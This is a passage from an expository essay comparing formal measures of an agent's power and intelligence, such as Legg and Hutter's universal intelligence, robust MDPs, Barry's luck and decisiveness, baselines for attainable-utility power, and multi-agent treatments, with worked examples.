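If the weights add up to 1, the generalist always scores 0.4 and the specialist's score equals the weight on the factory, so the specialist scores higher whenever that weight is above 0.4. A firm that plans to keep its robot in a factory 60% of the time has a good reason to use 0.6. Someone who wants to know how capable the robots are in general has no such schedule and needs another reason for choosing the weights.

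### Universal intelligence

The best-known attempt to supply one comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into this formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, which may use everything the agent has observed so far, and $\mu$ is an environment, which returns observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. The set $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. The value $V^\pi_\mu$ is the policy's expected total reward in $\mu$.

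The weight depends on $K(\mu)$, the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 11 bits long has half that weight.

Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many. Unequal weights also let them answer a critic who invoked the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats any other on a uniform average over all problems. They chose the weights by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is preferable. If an intelligence test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3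 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and then 58, but few people would call 58 the intelligent answer. Giving simple environments more weight rewards, on average, agents that prefer simple explanations. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight because a bit has two possible values.

The weight depends on the length of an environment's description, not on how hard it is for an agent to do well there. A very complicated environment might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, even if it does nothing.

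Under these weights, generalists usually score higher than specialists. Legg and Hutter's example of a specialist is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess superbly and did nothing else. Chess gets little weight because its description is fairly long. They argue that a very basic learning program, which only keeps statistics on which action has brought the most reward after each observation, would score higher because it would find some regularity in almost every environment. Nobody can calculate the exact scores, since no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

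### Competence and situation

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence scores a fixed policy across different environments, whereas measures of power score the situation an agent is in. An engineer who follows the same policy in a prison cell as in her workshop has the same universal intelligence in both places, but far less power in the cell.

In Legg and Hutter's model, the environment also supplies the rewards, so changing the environment can change the goal. The agent has to learn its goal from the rewards it receives, while attainable-utility power assumes that the agent knows its goal from the start. Legg and Hutter point out that animal experiments have the same complication, because a rat that fails a task may be bad at it or may not have worked out what the task is.

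A modeller could instead average a measure of power over environments, but an agent's environment is part of its situation. Suppose the lock on Ann's door is part of the environment, and the range gives equal weight to a locked door and an unlocked one. Ann and Ben are both in the state "inside", so both now have an attainable-utility power of $(0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75$. The average has removed the only difference between them. A wide range of environments makes more sense for measuring competence, because the engineer keeps her skills when she moves.

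### Changing the reference machine

The length of the shortest description depends on the reference machine, just as the length of a text depends on the language. One machine can simulate another with a fixed program, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when the task is to predict a sequence of digits, this change can add only a fixed number of wrong predictions, however long the sequence.

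It is less reassuring for a weighted average, because $c$ extra bits divide an environment's weight by $2^c$. One bit is enough to reverse the ranking of the two robots. If the factory's description is one bit shorter than the other two, the weights are in the ratio 2:1:1, and the specialist scores 0.5 against the other robot's 0.4.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a change of machine can change the order of agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be if nothing restricts the choice of machine. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations, and that the discount weights on future rewards have a finite total. The assumption that matters most is their definition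 of a *universal prior*. Any set of weights qualifies if every environment has a positive weight and the total is at most 1. (For the priors in their proofs, a program must also be able to approximate the weights from below.)

A universal prior can therefore give 99.9% of the weight to one environment and divide the rest among the others. Suppose that in this environment one first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other leads to a reward of 1 forever. A policy that starts with the bad action scores at most 0.001, and every other policy scores at least 0.999. Anyone who knows a given agent's first action can make that agent score badly by choosing a prior that favors an environment where that action is the bad one.

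Even AIXI, the theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward under a universal prior, can score almost 0 on universal intelligence if the measure uses a different universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same prior as it does.

Leike and Hutter also show that for any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, there is a universal prior under which the policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their *dogmatic prior* gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The agent therefore does best by following that policy, unless it expects very little reward from doing so.

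Dominance, which ranks states without weights, can't rank policies. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. If one policy beats another in some environment, a different environment rewards the loser and punishes the winner when their actions first differ. So if two policies ever earn different rewards, each beats the other in some environment, and a modeller can put either ahead by choosing the weights.

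### Looking for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their rigged universal machines are unnatural, but they know of no accepted test for a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one by imagining universal machines that simulate one another at random, with shorter simulation programs more likely. He looked for the long-run share of each machine, but no such stable distribution exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that can simulate some standard machine with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. This requirement also wouldn't rule out much. With the dogmatic prior's parameter at 0.001, the rigged machine needs at most 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

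A more promising reply is to restrict the environments. Leike and Hutter note that in Markov decision processes where every state stays reachable, agents like AIXI learn to act optimally whatever their prior, provided that they grow ever more far-sighted. In these environments, no action can leave the agent with a reward of 0 forever. The prior therefore matters much less for an agent that keeps learning, but the choice between the two robots would still depend on the weights, because neither of them learns.

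Later work mostly accepts the dependence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats that AIXI with a bad prior may never come to act optimally. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) concludes more broadly that claims about a program's intelligence are subjective if they ignore the machine that interprets it, and offers a different formulation. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) critiques another measure, François Chollet's, and finds a similar dependence there, but allows that one could still fix a single programming language with as little built-in information as possible.

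*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defends the relativity of its measure by arguing that intelligence always concerns some domain of inputs and outputs. That seems right for the robots, since we can't say definitively which is more capable until someone lists the places where they might work. But accepting this relativity means giving up on a score that doesn't depend on such a list.

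Finding a natural machine would still leave another problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports scoring decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is strong if the aim is to measure capacity. Occam's razor is advice about what to believe when several explanations fit the data. It gives no reason to care less about an agent's performance in a hospital than in a factory just because the hospital takes longer to describe.

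The measure is still useful for rough comparisons. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it as a hypothetical yardstick for broad levels of machine intelligence, where the gaps between agents are large. An agent that does much better than another in nearly every environment will probably rank higher on any machine that people would seriously propose. The ranking is much less certain when two agents have different strengths.

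### A set of environments around the actual one

Using a policy's minimum reward across environments, instead of its average, avoids the need to choose weights. But over all computable environments, that minimum is 0 for every policy, because one of those environments gives no reward whatever the agent does. The minimum can distinguish policies only over a smaller set of environments.

*Robust Markov decision processes* have such a range. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, were concerned that the best policy can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, which people often estimate badly. Iyengar (2005), in *Robust dynamic programming*, took a similar approach, replacing the single probability distribution for each state and action with a set of them. The agent then looks for the policy with the best worst case:

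$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi, P)$$

where $P$ is a transition function, $R(\pi,P)$ is the policy's expected discounted reward and $\mathcal{P}$, the *uncertainty set*, contains the transition functions that the modeller considers plausible. One option that Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes is to include every transition function whose probabilities are all within some distance $\epsilon$ of the estimates.

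This method is for choosing policies, but a modeller can turn it into a measure of power by replacing each goal's optimal value with its best worst-case value. Suppose Ann's door has a stiff lock that opens on about half her tries, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Her value for leaving depends on $\epsilon$ as follows.

| $\epsilon$ | Worst chance per try | Value for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
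| 0.2 | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The modeller has to choose $\epsilon$, and data can help with that choice if the only worry is a bad estimate. If the lock opened on 50 of 100 tries, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.6, which gives Ann a value of 7.8. If it opened on 8 of 16 tries, the interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.75 and her value is 6.9. This approach is appealing because, by a result included in Grand-Clément, the chosen policy achieves at least its worst-case value with at least the probability that the set contains the true transition function. But someone still has to choose the confidence level, and Ann's score falls from 7.8 to 6.9 because the observer has less data, although the lock may be the same.

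Past data help little in judging how Ann would manage with a different lock, or how the flyer would manage if her airline were grounded. A grounding is a change in the world, so a sample of normal flights can't determine whether the set of environments should include it. The size of the set reflects which changes an ability must survive to count as robust, and the right choice of changes depends on what the measure is for.

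Convenience can also affect the range of environments. Iyengar showed that the standard results carry over if the uncertainty set is *rectangular*, meaning it allows every combination of the possibilities at different states. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, had already found that robustness requires almost no extra computation for suitable sets. But suppose a storm can close a town's north bridge or its south bridge, never both. A resident who finds one closed can walk to the other, so she can always leave. A rectangular set that allows each closure must also allow both at once, and in that worst case she can't leave. Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, calculating the worst case for even a single policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

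With several goals, the result also depends on whether the modeller averages over goals before or after taking the worst case over environments. Suppose a village has one road, which leads to either Paris or Lyon, and the two cities are the only goals. A villager can reach one of the two cities wherever the road leads, so averaging over goals first gives her a score of 0.5. Taking the worst case for each goal first gives her 0, because the worst case for each city is that the road leads to the other.

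### Knowing the environment and finding it out

Once a range contains several environments, the modeller must also decide whether the agent knows which one it is in. If it does, it can use the best policy for each. If it doesn't, a single policy has to serve in all of them, and the average can't be higher:

$$\sum_{\mu} w_\mu \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\mu} \ \ge\ \max_{\pi} \sum_{\mu} w_\mu V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

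The single policy on the right may include learning. An example in Grand-Clément's notes works like a hotel with two unmarked trams. One always goes to the beach, worth 1 to a guest, and the other always goes to a car park, worth 0. The trip takes one time step each way. An informed guest always takes the beach tram. A guest who learns tosses a coin for her first trip and from then on knows which tram goes to the beach. A guest who never adjusts does best to toss a coin every time.

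| | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Informed guest | 0.67 | 4.74 |
| Guest who learns | 0.42 | 4.29 |
| Guest who never adjusts | 0.33 | 2.37 |

The patient guest who learns gets about 90% of what the informed guest gets, and the impatient one about 62%.

Universal intelligence evaluates the same policy in every environment, so the agent always has to learn which environment it is in. Prior knowledge of one environment therefore earns little credit, however useful it is there. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes this point about AIXI, noting that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI and that agents that start with a lot of knowledge about Earth do better there.

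An agent can also learn only if it can recover from its mistakes. Clara can't search for the code to her safe, because one wrong code locks it for good. Ann can try all 10,000 codes on her keypad in turn, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ the value she gets for leaving is only 0.1% of what it would be if she knew the code. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, it is about 63%.

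## When good fortune is counted as power

Brian Barry introduced the distinction between luck and decisiveness in his 1980 article "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?". *Luck* is the probability that a person gets what she wants without trying, and *decisiveness* is how much trying adds to that probability. Their sum is her *success*, the probability that she gets what she wants if she tries.

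By these definitions, Ann and Ben are equally lucky. Suppose staying and leaving have equal weight, and waiting counts as not trying. Anyone who waits stays inside, which satisfies one of the two goals, so each has a luck of 0.5. Trying the door adds 0.5 for Ben and nothing for Ann. Luck therefore accounts for all of Ann's attainable-utility power and half of Ben's.

### Three voters

Dana sits on a three-member committee that decides by majority, and each member votes by an independent toss of a fair coin. Dana loses only if both of the others vote against her, which happens with probability 1/4, so her probability of success is 3/4. Her vote decides the outcome when the other two split, which happens half the time. In the remaining quarter of cases, both others vote as she does, and the committee would have reached the same decision without her support. The voting theorists Annick Laruelle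 and Federico Valenciano call this last quarter luck.

As van den Brink and Steffen (2012) point out in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, Barry used luck differently, to mean the chance that Dana would get what she wants if she didn't vote. Suppose the other two get their way when they agree and toss a coin when they split. In both cases Dana gets what she wants half the time, so her luck is 1/2, and voting adds only 1/4.

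| | Luck | Decisiveness | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laruelle and Valenciano | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Barry's definitions | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Dana's decisiveness is lower by Barry's definition because, when the others split, the coin would have given her the result she wanted half the time anyway. Van den Brink and Steffen also find Barry inconsistent, because he first defines decisiveness as the difference that trying makes and later in the essay uses the word for casting the critical vote.

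Barry's kind of luck matters most when some people never get to act. In an example from van den Brink and Steffen, three officials consider a proposal in turn, and it fails as soon as one of them says no. Suppose each is equally likely to favour or oppose it, independently of the others. The first and last officials then each get what they want 5/8 of the time. The first always acts, but the last acts only if both colleagues have said yes, which happens 1/4 of the time. Her decision is then final, so she gets what she wants. In the remaining 3/8, a colleague has already rejected a proposal that she would have rejected herself.

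Now suppose that Dana's two colleagues always vote as she does because they share her opinions. Her success rises to 1 and her decisiveness falls to 0, assuming they would not change their votes if she changed hers. If they were copying her instead, changing her vote would change all three, and she would decide every question. The meeting minutes would look the same in both cases.

Calling a unanimous vote luck is open to dispute. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, describes three assassins who push a car over a cliff, which takes at least two of them. None of the three makes a difference, since the other two would have succeeded anyway, but it would be odd to say that none of them helped. He treats each as a partial cause, because each is a necessary member of some pair that would have been enough. Dana is likewise a necessary member of two of the three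 pairs that could have carried the vote. This is a good reason not to call her part in a unanimous vote mere luck, but a weaker reason to include such votes in a measure of what she could change on her own.

A decisiveness of 0 also doesn't mean that Dana has no power. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) explains that, on Barry's account, a person has more power the more opposition she can overcome. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier but not more powerful. The political scientist Keith Dowding therefore defines power as the probability of getting what one wants if one acts, across all possible worlds that differ from this one only in other people's preferences. If we treat every combination of her colleagues' opinions as equally likely, Dana scores 3/4 by this definition, even if they in fact always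 agree with her.

If we read Dowding's definition as an average, though, it also includes some luck. A spectator who has no vote and "acts" by shouting from the gallery would get the decision he wants in half of those worlds, so he would score 1/2.

### Luck in attainable-utility power

The dead end scores 1/2 for the same reason as the spectator. The agent has no choice to make there, but on average it gets half of the most it could get.

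Whether this matters for comparisons depends on the expected reward of each state. Suppose every state has the same expected reward, $m$, and the agent commits to a policy before it learns its goal. Wherever the policy takes it, its expected reward at each step is $m$. The normalised weights on future steps add up to 1, so

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(s_t)\right] = m$$

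This holds for every starting state and every policy fixed in advance. An agent's attainable-utility power is then $m$ plus whatever it gains by choosing a policy to suit its goal:

- The dead end scores 1/2 + 0.
- The balcony room scores 1/2 + 1/(6(1+γ)), or about 0.500 + 0.088 when $\gamma = 0.9$.
- The open rooms score 1/2 + 1/6.

All three values contain the same 1/2, so subtracting it changes their proportions but not their order. A prisoner in the dead end has three-quarters as much power as someone with two open rooms on the original scale, but no power on the scale that leaves out luck.

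If expected rewards differ, luck can also change which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent faces a single unavoidable outcome whose reward is uniform between 0.8 and 1, and another can choose freely between two outcomes whose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. The first agent scores 0.9 and the second 2/3, even though having a choice adds nothing to the first agent's score and 1/6 to the second's. Such differences in expected reward are hard to avoid in practice. If the range of goals reflects what people usually want, being warm and well fed will have a higher expected reward than being cold and hungry, and a prisoner in a comfortable cell may outscore a poor person who can go anywhere.

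Oberman requires any measure of power to reflect the agent's ability to change outcomes (steering), not how good the available outcomes already are (luck). He concludes that attainable-utility power fails this test, because a state that gives the agent high reward whatever it does gets a high score without any steering. The example of the single good outcome shows that he is right about the measure in general. When expected rewards are equal, the fault is less serious, because the scale has the wrong zero point but the ranking still reflects steering.

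Turner and colleagues' comparison over permutations is less prone to counting good fortune as power. The one high reward and the two ordinary ones can be assigned to the three outcomes in three ways, and the agent with a choice scores higher in two of them. In those two, the high reward belongs to one of the outcomes on offer, and the free choice scores 0.907 against 0.5 for the unavoidable outcome. When the unavoidable outcome has the high reward, it scores 0.9 against 0.667 for the free choice.

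Oberman's condition is harder to satisfy than it looks. He holds that his own measure of a person's power, the value she can guarantee for every possible goal, satisfies it. Comparing two situations across every goal does rule out luck, because a situation with only one possible future can't dominate one with a different future. But he uses the value of her actual goal to put a number on her loss of power. In one of his examples, the person has only one available action, so she never had anything to steer. An adviser gradually moves her from a state worth 1 to a state worth 0, and the part of the index that records such moves rises to its maximum. She has lost something, but the steering condition would class it as good fortune rather than power.

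### Subtracting a baseline

The obvious fix is to subtract what the agent would get without exercising any choice. If expected rewards are equal, every policy that ignores the agent's goal gives the same baseline, but otherwise the modeller has to choose which of these policies to use.

One candidate baseline is the *best fixed policy*, the policy that does best on average when the agent must commit before learning its goal. Another is to choose at random among the available actions. The table compares these baselines in four situations. In the third, the agent can choose between two outcomes, one with a reward drawn uniformly from 0.8 to 1 and the other with a reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In the fourth, a poisoned patient holds an antidote, and every goal in the range gives a reward of 1 for surviving and 0 for dying.

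| | Attainable-utility power | Gain over best fixed policy | Gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good outcome | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| Two ordinary outcomes | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| One good, one ordinary | 0.907 | 0.007 | 0.207 |
| Antidote | 1.000 | 0 | 0.500 |

Both baselines remove the luck in the first row, but they rank the agents in the second and third rows differently by how much each gains from choice. In the third row, the best fixed policy is to take the good outcome every time. This is rarely a mistake, so the agent gains little over that baseline. It gains much more over a random choice, which would often produce the worse outcome.

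The antidote example shows the problem with using the best fixed policy as the baseline. The patient's life depends on what she does, but she would do the same thing for every goal, so her gain is 0. This baseline measures how much an agent benefits from being able to act differently for different goals. That is reasonable to measure, but few people would say the patient has no power over whether she lives.

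Measured against random choice, the patient has some power, but the amount depends on how the modeller lists her actions. If she has ten buttons, nine of which release the antidote, random choice saves her 90% of the time and her gain falls from 0.5 to 0.1, even though she can bring about the same results as before.

Doing nothing is closest to what Barry meant by not trying. The patient who does nothing dies, so her gain is 1. But it isn't always clear what counts as doing nothing. A driver on a motorway might do nothing by letting go of the wheel, by holding it still or by carrying on as usual, with very different results. In the third row of the table, the agent's gain is 0.007 if waiting leads to the good outcome and 0.407 if it leads to the ordinary one.

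One advantage of using usual behaviour as the baseline is that we can observe it. Oberman takes this approach when he measures an adviser's power by how far the adviser can move events from the course they would otherwise have taken. He acknowledges that this baseline is still the modeller's choice. It is how the person acted before she had an adviser, and her ability to manage alone may fade if she stops using it.

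Subtracting any baseline hides a difference that people care about. Suppose a nurse would give the patient the antidote anyway. The patient's gain over doing nothing is then 0, as it is for a patient with no antidote and no nurse, although the first patient will certainly live and the second will certainly die. Reporting the baseline and the gain separately, as Barry did with luck and decisiveness, is safer than reporting only their sum or only the gain.

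### Goals that come true by chance

Goal-attainment power doesn't use rewards, but it can still include luck, because one outcome may satisfy several goals at once. Suppose a person has eight possible goals, and we score only the outcome she ends up with, ignoring any goal she attained before she started. In the first situation, she has no choice, and the only possible outcome satisfies four of the goals. In the second, she can choose between two outcomes, one satisfying only the first goal and the other only the second. Her goal-attainment power is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits in the first situation and $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit in the second. The exponent makes no difference here because every capability is 0 or 1. Her empowerment is 0 bits in the first situation and 1 bit in the second, so the two measures rank the situations in opposite orders.

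Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have a result that corrects for this kind of luck. They call it the *satisfaction floor*, and it uses two numbers:

- The *efficacy*, $\bar P$, is the probability that the person attains the goal she is pursuing, averaged over all her possible goals.
- The *specificity*, $\bar K$, is the expected number of goals that come true, whether she was pursuing them or not.

With $N$ goals, $\bar K/N$ is the probability that a goal picked at random, with no connection to what she was doing, comes true. The floor compares her success rate with this chance rate:

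$$I(G;\xi \mid s)\ \ge\ \bar P\log_2\frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N} + (1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}$$

The left-hand side is goal revelation, the information an observer could get about her goal from the course of events. The right-hand side is 0 when she succeeds exactly as often as she would by chance. The formula assumes all the goals are equally likely and allows them to overlap.

In the first situation, she attains four of her eight possible goals, so $\bar P$ is 0.5. Four goals always come true, so $\bar K/N$ is also 0.5, and the floor is 0. In the second situation, she succeeds with two of the eight goals, so $\bar P$ is 0.25. Exactly one goal comes true each time, so the chance rate is 0.125, and the floor is

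$$0.25\log_2\frac{0.25}{0.125} + 0.75\log_2\frac{0.75}{0.875} \approx 0.083 \text{ bits}$$

This ranks the person with a choice higher. The figure is small partly because she can do nothing about six of her goals, and partly because it is a lower bound. If she chooses by coin toss whenever her goal is one of those six, the goal revelation is 0.25 bits, three times the lower bound.

The floor has an advantage over most of the measures so far, because one can calculate it from records of what happened. Suppose a company's records show that users of its assistant have eight equally common goals, that 70% of users get what they came for, and that the average session satisfies two goals. The chance rate is 25% and the floor is 0.64 bits. The company then redesigns the assistant to do far more by default. Now 80% of users get what they came for, but the average session satisfies six goals, so the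 chance rate is 75% and the floor falls to 0.01 bits. Although more users succeed, what they get depends much less on what they wanted.

Users may well prefer the second version, which is the choice in the title of Barry's article. The company could use the floor to detect that users are now relying on the defaults. To calculate it, the company has to know what each user was trying to do, which it often can't learn from ordinary records. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also advise against training a system to raise the floor, because rewarding a system on a measurement corrupts that measurement.

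There are two reasons not to treat the floor as a measure of power in its own right. First, it is also positive when a person does *worse* than chance. If she never attains the goal she pursues, and four of the other seven always come true instead, the floor is 1 bit, so one must check that $\bar P$ is larger than $\bar K/N$. Second, the floor has the same problem with the antidote as the best fixed policy does. If the person can choose between an outcome that satisfies all eight goals and one that satisfies none, she always chooses the first. Her success rate and the chance rate are both 100%, so the floor is 0.

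### Favourable circumstances

A person can also be lucky in the choices available to her. Suppose an islander can leave only by a ferry that runs on one day in ten, at random, and offers four destinations. Counting only the places the ferry can take her, she has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of empowerment on a day when it runs and 0 on any other day, for an average of 0.2 bits. If she has to name a destination before she knows whether the ferry will run, her empowerment is also 0.2 bits, because her choice affects where she ends up only one time in ten.

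Subtracting a baseline would be the wrong way to deal with this luck. On a ferry day, the islander decides where she goes, and she wouldn't end up at the second port if she wanted the third. She was lucky that the ferry ran, but she doesn't owe her arrival to luck in Barry's sense. Lukes and Haglund make a similar point about people in powerful jobs, who may have been very lucky to get them but still have the power.

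Both 2 and 0.2 can be correct, because they measure different things. The philosopher Peter Morriss separates *ableness*, which is what a person can do in her actual circumstances, from *ability*, which is what she can do over a wider range of circumstances. The islander's ableness is 2 bits on one day and 0 on the next. The 0.2 is closer to a measure of her ability, with each kind of day weighted by how often it occurs. Ableness is the relevant measure for someone who needs to know whether she can get to a hospital tonight, and ability is the relevant one for someone comparing life on two islands.

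The average also distinguishes people whose ableness is the same on most days. If the islander's neighbour is too ill to board a ferry, both have 0 bits on nine days out of ten, but the islander averages 0.2 and her neighbour 0. An ability can also be described without weighting by frequency, though. Most people would judge the stranded tennis player's serve by the days when she has a court, a ball and a racket, however rare those days are. By that standard, the islander's ability to travel is 2 bits.

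Abizadeh raises the same issue with an example about weather. A farmer owns a machine that can make it rain on a dry day but can't stop the rain on a wet one. One day she needs rain and is ready to use the machine if the sky stays clear, but it rains anyway, so she leaves the machine idle. Abizadeh argues that she has the power to ensure rain that day and has exercised it, even though she didn't cause the rain.

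Suppose it rains naturally on 30% of days, and the goals of having rain and having a dry day are weighted equally. On a wet day, the farmer gets rain whatever she does, so her average success is 0.5, all of it luck. On a dry day, she can have either, so her average success is 1, half of it luck. Over all days, the machine adds an average of 0.35 to her success. Abizadeh's farmer is safe because she would have had rain whatever the weather did, a claim that covers dry days as well as wet ones. If the range includes only the wet day, her machine gives her no more control than a neighbour without one has. The disagreement about whether she exercised power seems to come from using these two different ranges.

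### Getting one's way without trying

Luck in these examples has been a matter of chance, but Dowding thinks it can also be built into a society. He calls groups *systematically lucky* if their place in the social structure brings them what they want without effort. This kind of luck is closer to fortune or destiny than to a lottery win. His main example is capitalists. Governments in competitive democracies have to win the next election, so they avoid the disruption of moving to a socialist economy, and owners of capital benefit without having to do anything.

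Dowding warns against assuming that someone powerful must be holding powerless people back. Groups can fail because they find it hard to organise, even if nobody opposes them. To tell luck from power, he proposes asking what would happen if somebody challenged a group's interests. Only a powerful group could respond to such a challenge.

Lukes and Haglund object that this takes politics out of inequality. They give three main reasons:

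- Capitalists constrain politicians simply by going about their business, because a government's chances of re-election depend on how they invest.
- Winning once may be luck, but if a group's interests keep matching what happens, something must be keeping the match in place, and they think it is unequal power.
- The Scandinavian countries distribute income and welfare very differently from other capitalist countries, so how much power capitalists have is partly a political choice.

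They also doubt that the difficulty of organising comes only from the group itself, since employers in the United States face only mild penalties for breaking labour law and can draw out a dispute until workers run out of money. More generally, they argue that no definition of power is morally or politically neutral.

Their first reason is the strongest, and it is an objection to the baseline. Dowding counts the normal running of a business as not trying, because the owner isn't doing anything political. But investing is an action, and the owner could stop. If the baseline were an owner who did nothing, much of what Dowding calls luck would count as decisiveness. The third reason shows that the advantage depends on institutions, which Dowding could accept, since he says it comes from how society is structured. But it also shows that the word "luck" is likely to mislead, because most people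 don't expect governments to be able to remove luck by passing laws.

Abizadeh goes further and argues that some people have power precisely because they don't need to act. He imagines a mafia godfather whose henchmen anticipate his wishes and carry them out without being told. When a police officer starts building a case against him, they kill the officer before the godfather has heard of the threat. By Barry's definitions, the godfather's luck is 1 and his decisiveness is 0. Yet any gangster who has to give orders and check that they are followed would envy him.

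Abizadeh calls this *elicitory power*, the power to get welcome outcomes other than through one's intentional actions. He tests for it by asking whether an outcome would occur if the agent were to favour it. The godfather passes, because his henchmen would try to bring about whatever he wanted. Van den Brink and Steffen credit Matthew Braham with a contrasting example, in which a man who wants to be rich is lying on a beach when a seagull drops a diamond in his lap. The seagull would have dropped it even if the man had wanted something else.

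Considering a range of goals separates these two cases, even though neither man does anything. Suppose each has eight possible wishes, all equally likely, and no outcome satisfies two of them. The man on the beach gets what he wants only if he wishes for riches, so his success rate is 1/8, while the godfather's is 1. The satisfaction floor is 0 for the man on the beach, who does no better than chance, and 3 bits for the godfather. The godfather can score above 0 without acting because the measure depends only on how well events match a person's goal, not on whether the person's actions caused the match.

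Subtracting what happens when the agent does nothing would give both men a score of 0. If Abizadeh is right about the godfather, this baseline subtracts too much. A measure should subtract the part of a person's success that would stay the same if she wanted something else.

Most of the formal measures can't represent the godfather as described. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends on the present state and the action, and the godfather's wishes are neither. A modeller could treat forming a wish as an action, or add silent orders to the godfather's list of actions, and the godfather would then score as highly as a boss who shouts his orders. This seems right, but the modeller has to make that choice, and to make it they need to know that the henchmen respond to the godfather's wishes and don't merely share them.

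Barry, Dowding and Abizadeh agree about more cases than their definitions suggest. Abizadeh describes the owner of a giant corporation who would move it abroad if taxes rose. The government knows this and keeps taxes low, and the owner never has to speak to anyone. Abizadeh counts this as power, and it also passes Dowding's test, because the owner could respond to a challenge. The godfather's case may depend on why his henchmen obey him. If they are afraid of him, he can punish disobedience, and all three writers could call him powerful. If they serve him only out of devotion, he gets everything he wants while they remain devoted, but he may have no way to respond if they stop.

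## How the behaviour of other agents enters the measure

Ella wants to leave a hall that has two doors. A guard stands outside one of them, and nobody can get past him. She has to pick a door before she can see where he is. If she knows that he always stands at the left door, she takes the right one and gets out with probability 1. If he picks a door at random, her chance is 1/2. If he can watch her choose and then move to the same door, her chance is 0.

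Ella's abilities and the hall are the same each time. As with the godfather and his henchmen, what she can bring about depends on what someone else would do, so any measure of her power needs an assumption about the guard.

### Four treatments of the guard

The simplest assumption is that the guard follows a fixed policy, which the modeller makes part of the transition function, as with Ann's porter. All three guards above have fixed policies, including the one who reacts to Ella, so this assumption can produce any of the three scores. Because the policy can't change, the guard in the model would stay at the left door even if Ella left by the right one every day for a year. A real guard would probably notice. The standard forms of attainable-utility power and empowerment treat other agents this way.

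A modeller could instead assume that both parties have adjusted to each other. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each party's policy is a best response to the others' policies, so nobody gains by changing theirs alone. The modeller fixes the guard's goal and assumes that everyone responds optimally, but leaves his behaviour open. If he wants to stop Ella and can't see her choice, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, and her chance of getting out is 1/2. If he wants her to get out but they can't talk, there are several equilibria, and the modeller has to pick one. In one equilibrium, he chooses left and she chooses right, and she always gets out. In another, each of them tosses a coin, and she gets out only half the time, but neither can improve on that by changing alone.

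A modeller who doesn't know what the guard wants can average over the guard's possible goals. Suppose he stands at the left door if he wants to watch the traffic and at the right door if he wants shade, and the first goal is twice as likely as the second. Ella's best choice is the right door, which gives her a 2/3 chance of avoiding him. To calculate this, the modeller has to specify the possible goals, their weights and the behaviour each goal produces.

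The most cautious assumption is that the guard does whatever is worst for Ella. The measure then has to specify only his abilities, including what he can see and when. If he sees her choice first, her chance of getting out is 0. If they choose at the same time, she can guarantee a chance of 1/2 by tossing a coin. If she sees his choice first, she always gets out. This assumption can therefore produce all three of the original scores, depending on who, if anyone, sees the other's choice first.

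### Power as the best reply to what others do

Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* extends attainable-utility power to several players. Turner, who supervised the project, first considered assuming that the other players would harm the agent as much as possible, whatever its goal. The definition they settled on takes the other players' strategies as given.

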